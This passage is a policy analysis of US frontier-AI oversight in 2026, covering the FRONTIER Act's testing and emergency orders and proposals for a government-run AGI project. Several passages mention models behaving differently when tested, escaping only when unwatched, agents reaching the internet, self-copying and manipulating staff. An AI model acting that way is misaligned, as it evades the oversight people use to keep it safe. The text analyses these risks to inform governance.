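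S. 2938 sets no deadline for the tests and does not say whether a company can release a model while testing continues. If a company only has to start testing before release, the results may come too late to matter. If it has to finish, a backlog at the Department of Energy could act as an unofficial ban.

Setting up the system would also take time. If the FRONTIER Act became law in March 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due that September. Even if the first licence were issued immediately, the largest companies could wait until September 2028 to hire a verifier. The verifier's first report might take another six months, by which time the models in use today would probably be obsolete.

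The June export controls on Anthropic show why companies fear a government veto. Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That is a plausible safety reason, but without published criteria, outsiders could not rule out a political motive.

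The FRONTIER Act would make such orders harder to misuse. The commerce secretary would have to explain the danger and say what would end the order. A company could ask for a rapid hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. The company could then go to court. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. No federal official could use another law to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

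These safeguards have limits. The secretary could issue the first order on a preliminary judgement, and without warning if the danger seemed too urgent. The 45 days is also more than twice as long as the June controls lasted. An administration could also argue that it was acting on different grounds, such as foreign access to the technology.

Officials could also show favouritism by failing to act. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to respond. Congress would receive copies of the orders issued but no list of the warnings ignored. Requiring the secretary to explain in writing why they rejected a verifier's warning would make such favouritism easier to detect.

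### What a pass can prove

A compulsory test could make people trust a model more than they should. Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the runs are independent and typical of real use, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day would behave dangerously 10,000 times a day.

A test of that size would almost certainly miss anything as rare as the break-ins Anthropic found in July.

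Running more tests would not help if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. The Canary Institute points out that a company under pressure to report fewer escapes could train a model not to attempt them, or accidentally train it to attempt them only when nobody was watching. Either outcome would reduce the number of reported escapes. Testers would need to vary their methods, examine the model's internal workings and compare test results with its behaviour in ordinary use.

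The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to state what they examined, how they examined it and what the company withheld from them. Companies would have to publish a summary of the findings and the full report, but they could redact details to protect, for example, trade secrets or national security. A customer who read only the summary might not learn how little the tests had covered.

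## Should the most capable models be built under government control?

The bills before Congress would let companies build their models but require someone else to check them. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers think that will not be enough for the most capable models. They want the government involved before training starts, with the models built in a secure institution that the government protects and at least partly directs. As of December 2026, the US government does not appear to have started such a project, though it has found other ways to influence the companies.

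### Why a test before release may come too late

The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do harm before customers have it, so testing it just before release can be too late. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that during training or internal use, someone could steal the weights, a developer could misuse the model, or the model could copy itself to outside machines.

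The Harris brothers also cite sabotage as a reason to protect the whole site. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre worth about $2 billion. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. A company that lost its secure site would have to stop work or move to a less secure one, where the weights would be easier to steal. But the brothers say preventing this attack would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. A company could afford that without a national project, if someone told it about the weakness.

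Aschenbrenner's main objection to regulation is that it is too slow. In "IV. The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a period when AI automates AI research and the situation changes every week. Safety tests on a new model look ambiguous, and researchers want to delay the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Competing companies would struggle to agree on a delay, whereas a single project could choose to "spend some of our lead" on safety.

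The arguments about theft and accidents support earlier protection, which a law could also require of private companies. The argument about speed is harder to answer with regulation, but it depends on AI progress becoming as fast as Aschenbrenner expects.

### Four designs for a central project

Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with AI companies to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He considers it possible but less likely that AI researchers will become military employees. The leading AI companies and cloud providers would form a joint venture with the government, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He predicts this will be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

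The Harris brothers concluded from their interviews that the Department of Energy should probably lead the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they spoke to, including some in government, thought officials would be bad at running it day to day. The companies would therefore build the model, while the department supervised security, control of the model and the chain of command.

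Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to reduce the risks if the US government takes direct control of developing AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. She takes no position on whether such a centralized project is a good idea.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the companies. Belfield bases the idea on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, a private company builds the aircraft, and allies contribute money in return for access. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and high costs.

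| | Situational Awareness | Harris and Harris | Hastings-Woodhouse | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Joint venture of government, AI companies and cloud providers | Public-private partnership; investors earn returns from models that are safe to sell | Direct government control, possibly through contracts | Partnership of the US, allied governments and companies |
| **Staff** | A few hundred researchers under constant monitoring | Company researchers and vetted contractors | Government staff and contractors | Company experts, under strict vetting |
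| **Location** | A secure site with isolated data centres | New data centres in remote parts of the US | Isolated data centres | Data centres in the US |
| **Oversight** | Congress; the Senate might confirm key officials | Energy Department, with several people approving major decisions | Civilian expert board with legal powers, plus auditors | US government decides; allies and companies can object or leave |

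### What the designs would change

A central project would give thieves fewer targets. Suppose three companies have similar models, and each has a 10% chance of having its model stolen in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. With a single project as secure as each company, the chance would be 10%. That advantage would disappear if foreign intelligence services focused on the project enough to raise its risk above 27%. A successful thief might also get every company's methods at once.

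Most of the designs would also improve security. Situational Awareness calls for researchers to work in rooms built for classified material and for more than one person to approve any code before it runs. Aschenbrenner wants equally strict protection for the machines that serve the model to users, which would make the model hard to sell to the public. Belfield suggests giving users in allied countries access through a central service, or letting licensed organisations in each country hold copies of the weights. The central service would be safer, since every copy is another target.

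Isolated data centres would limit the harm a misbehaving model could do outside them. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any technical employee halt a training run through a designated colleague who has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause within an hour, and extending it would require approval from increasingly senior people.

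If the same rule had covered tests at OpenAI, the staff who saw agents reach the internet in May could themselves have stopped the agents. The rule would have helped less on 27 June, when the staff who investigated the alert saw no need to stop.

The designs differ most on the power to act. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board that votes at several points in a model's development:

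- before the main training run;
- after that run, before further training to refine the model;
- before staff start using the model internally;
- before the model gets access to more data, systems or computing power.

At each point, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Work could continue only if more than a simple majority of the board agreed. This reverses the burden of proof in the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary would have to find an imminent danger before stopping a model.

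Such a board would have more power than its closest precedent, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can recommend changes at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The department must respond to those recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A strict board would therefore have to pause the project, perhaps for a long time, and the president and Congress would have to tolerate the pause while China continued its own work.

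The other three proposals are vaguer. Harris and Harris want the project to be able to stop after a serious security breach, or if the evidence suggests that people could not control the finished system, but they do not settle who would decide. Aschenbrenner wants a "sane chain of command" and admits that hardly anyone has worked out what it would look like. In Belfield's partnership, the allies could threaten to withdraw their money, chips or researchers but would not have a veto.

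### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The original Manhattan Project served only the US military and had no commercial product, whereas frontier models already have millions of customers and private investors have paid for most of their development.

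The government would struggle to replace that money. Harris and Harris cite forecasts that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal spending that Congress approves each year. Buying the AI companies at market prices would cost trillions, according to Belfield, and seizing them would provoke strong legal and political opposition. Employees at these companies also receive much of their pay in shares, so they would lose a lot of money if the companies could no longer profit from their best models.

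Boeing is a closer comparison, and Aschenbrenner uses it too. The company built bombers with the military, then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Today it can sell stealth fighters only to the government but can sell civilian jets to others. An AI project could likewise keep the most capable models for the government and let companies sell weaker ones.

But Boeing's military work came first, whereas AI companies already sell a product that customers would not want to lose. A fighter and an airliner are also different machines, while the same AI model can help a bank find flaws in its software and help a spy exploit them.

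The Manhattan Project is also a poor model for oversight. Officials hid its funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they had no vote. They supported using it against Japan, and many scientists on the project disagreed. Aschenbrenner recognises the problem and wants Congress involved this time.

The Manhattan Project was hard to stop. It began as a race against Nazi Germany, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its first bomb that July. The war with Japan gave officials a new reason to finish. An AI project that began as a race with China could also continue after the original reason for hurrying had gone.

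### Concentrated power, secrecy and a new race

Supporters and opponents of government control both worry about concentrated power, but they disagree about whether companies or governments are more dangerous. Aschenbrenner argues that no chief executive should control superintelligence. He writes that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, while the special governance structures at AI companies failed the first time they were tested. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman also argues, from the left, that oligarchs should not control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction.

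David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned in June that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already happening. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that calls for political control accompany every major technological revolution.

Aschenbrenner's defence of government has a weakness, because officers who refuse illegal orders can stop a leader only if the leader needs them. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would already be doing most of their work. An official in charge of a national project could do the same. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee serving a four-year term might become more powerful than any leader in history.

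The brothers propose dividing control. Several people would have to approve major decisions, and the project would check those people for signs of blackmail or foreign influence. No one would be allowed to question a highly persuasive model without others present. The brothers drew ideas from the rules for nuclear weapons, but operators of those weapons have only a few choices, such as where to aim and whether to launch. People can ask an AI model to do almost anything, so deciding which requests need approval would be harder.

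A board with legal powers would solve only part of the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety, and her paper does not cover concentrated power. The board could stop an unsafe model, but it might have no authority to stop a president from using a safe one against political opponents.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect and can lead officials to misjudge their rivals. Belfield points to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Officials running a secret AI project could make the same mistake about China and take risks to catch up when they were already ahead. He suggests more internal debate, protection for whistleblowers and strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

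Hastings-Woodhouse would add a formal way to dissent. A panel from outside an employee's chain of command would judge the employee's complaint, and a representative could present it to keep the employee anonymous. This should help leaders hear bad news, but the public would still depend on those leaders to disclose it.

Strict security would also leave the project with fewer researchers. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of his company's researchers were born abroad. The brothers propose expanding a programme that lets American national laboratories give foreign specialists limited access to secrets. But even researchers who passed the checks might not want the job. Belfield describes government facilities with cramped, stuffy rooms, where staff may need permission to attend a conference abroad. Limiting the strictest rules to a core team would help only partly,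 because rival employers most want the people on that team.

A national project might also intensify the race with China. Harris and Harris think the project's energy use would make it impossible to hide. They expect China to speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American project, and they want the United States to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the start. They acknowledge the risk of escalation but reply that China is already racing and that private development would provoke China too. That reply is weaker as a defense of sabotage than of research, because China would probably see an attack by the US government as more threatening than a new model from a private company.

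Belfield uses his own judgement to rank private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts a national project first for security but last for avoiding a hostile race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. The allied project comes first on those three and last on feasibility. He argues that including allies would make a surprise attack harder to plan in secret, because several governments would have to know about it, so China would have less reason to fear one.

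### Government guards at private data centres

The government could protect frontier models without owning them. A company would keep its model and its researchers but do its most sensitive work in a data centre that the government helped secure. Agencies would vet anyone with access to the model's weights and would test the defences by attacking them. The June memorandum NSPM-11 already lets agencies offer some of this help, but companies can decline it.

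This would provide much of the protection against theft expected from a national project, while leaving several companies competing. It would work better for training and internal research than for serving models to the public. Containment would improve only if the company also isolated its tests. The arrangement would not by itself give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model, but Congress could create a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes and give it authority over private developers. The agency guarding the building would then have no say over whether training continued.

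This option fits the evidence best of those considered here. Governments' clearest advantage is in guarding files on isolated networks, and the case for letting them direct the research is much weaker. The main drawback is that competing companies would still be tempted to rush, so the board would have to apply the same rules to all of them.

The Defense Production Act is a more forceful route, since it lets the president make companies accept government contracts that national defence requires. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the act to claim so much computing power that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. It is uncertain whether the government could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

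### What the US government did in 2026

The Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic early in the year, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Fortune's AI editor thought this would have been "a sort of soft nationalization" of the company's production.

On 5 June, Trump said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI's Sam Altman had already privately suggested a government stake to officials. He had in mind 5% of each leading company, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic had not held such talks by early July, according to PYMNTS (2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). When TIME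 later asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A 5% stake would give the government a financial interest in selling models that its own agencies are supposed to test. It would not protect model weights or give the government control of a release. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June would transfer much more, through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and get seats on company boards. Its directors might be able to vote against a dangerous release, but they would also have a reason to want the profits.

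By December there was no public sign that the government had taken a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, or that it was building its own frontier model. S. 2938 would ask the energy secretary to consider options including nationalisation, but Congress has not passed it. The strongest control the government used was the June export order against Anthropic, which left the company free to train its next model.
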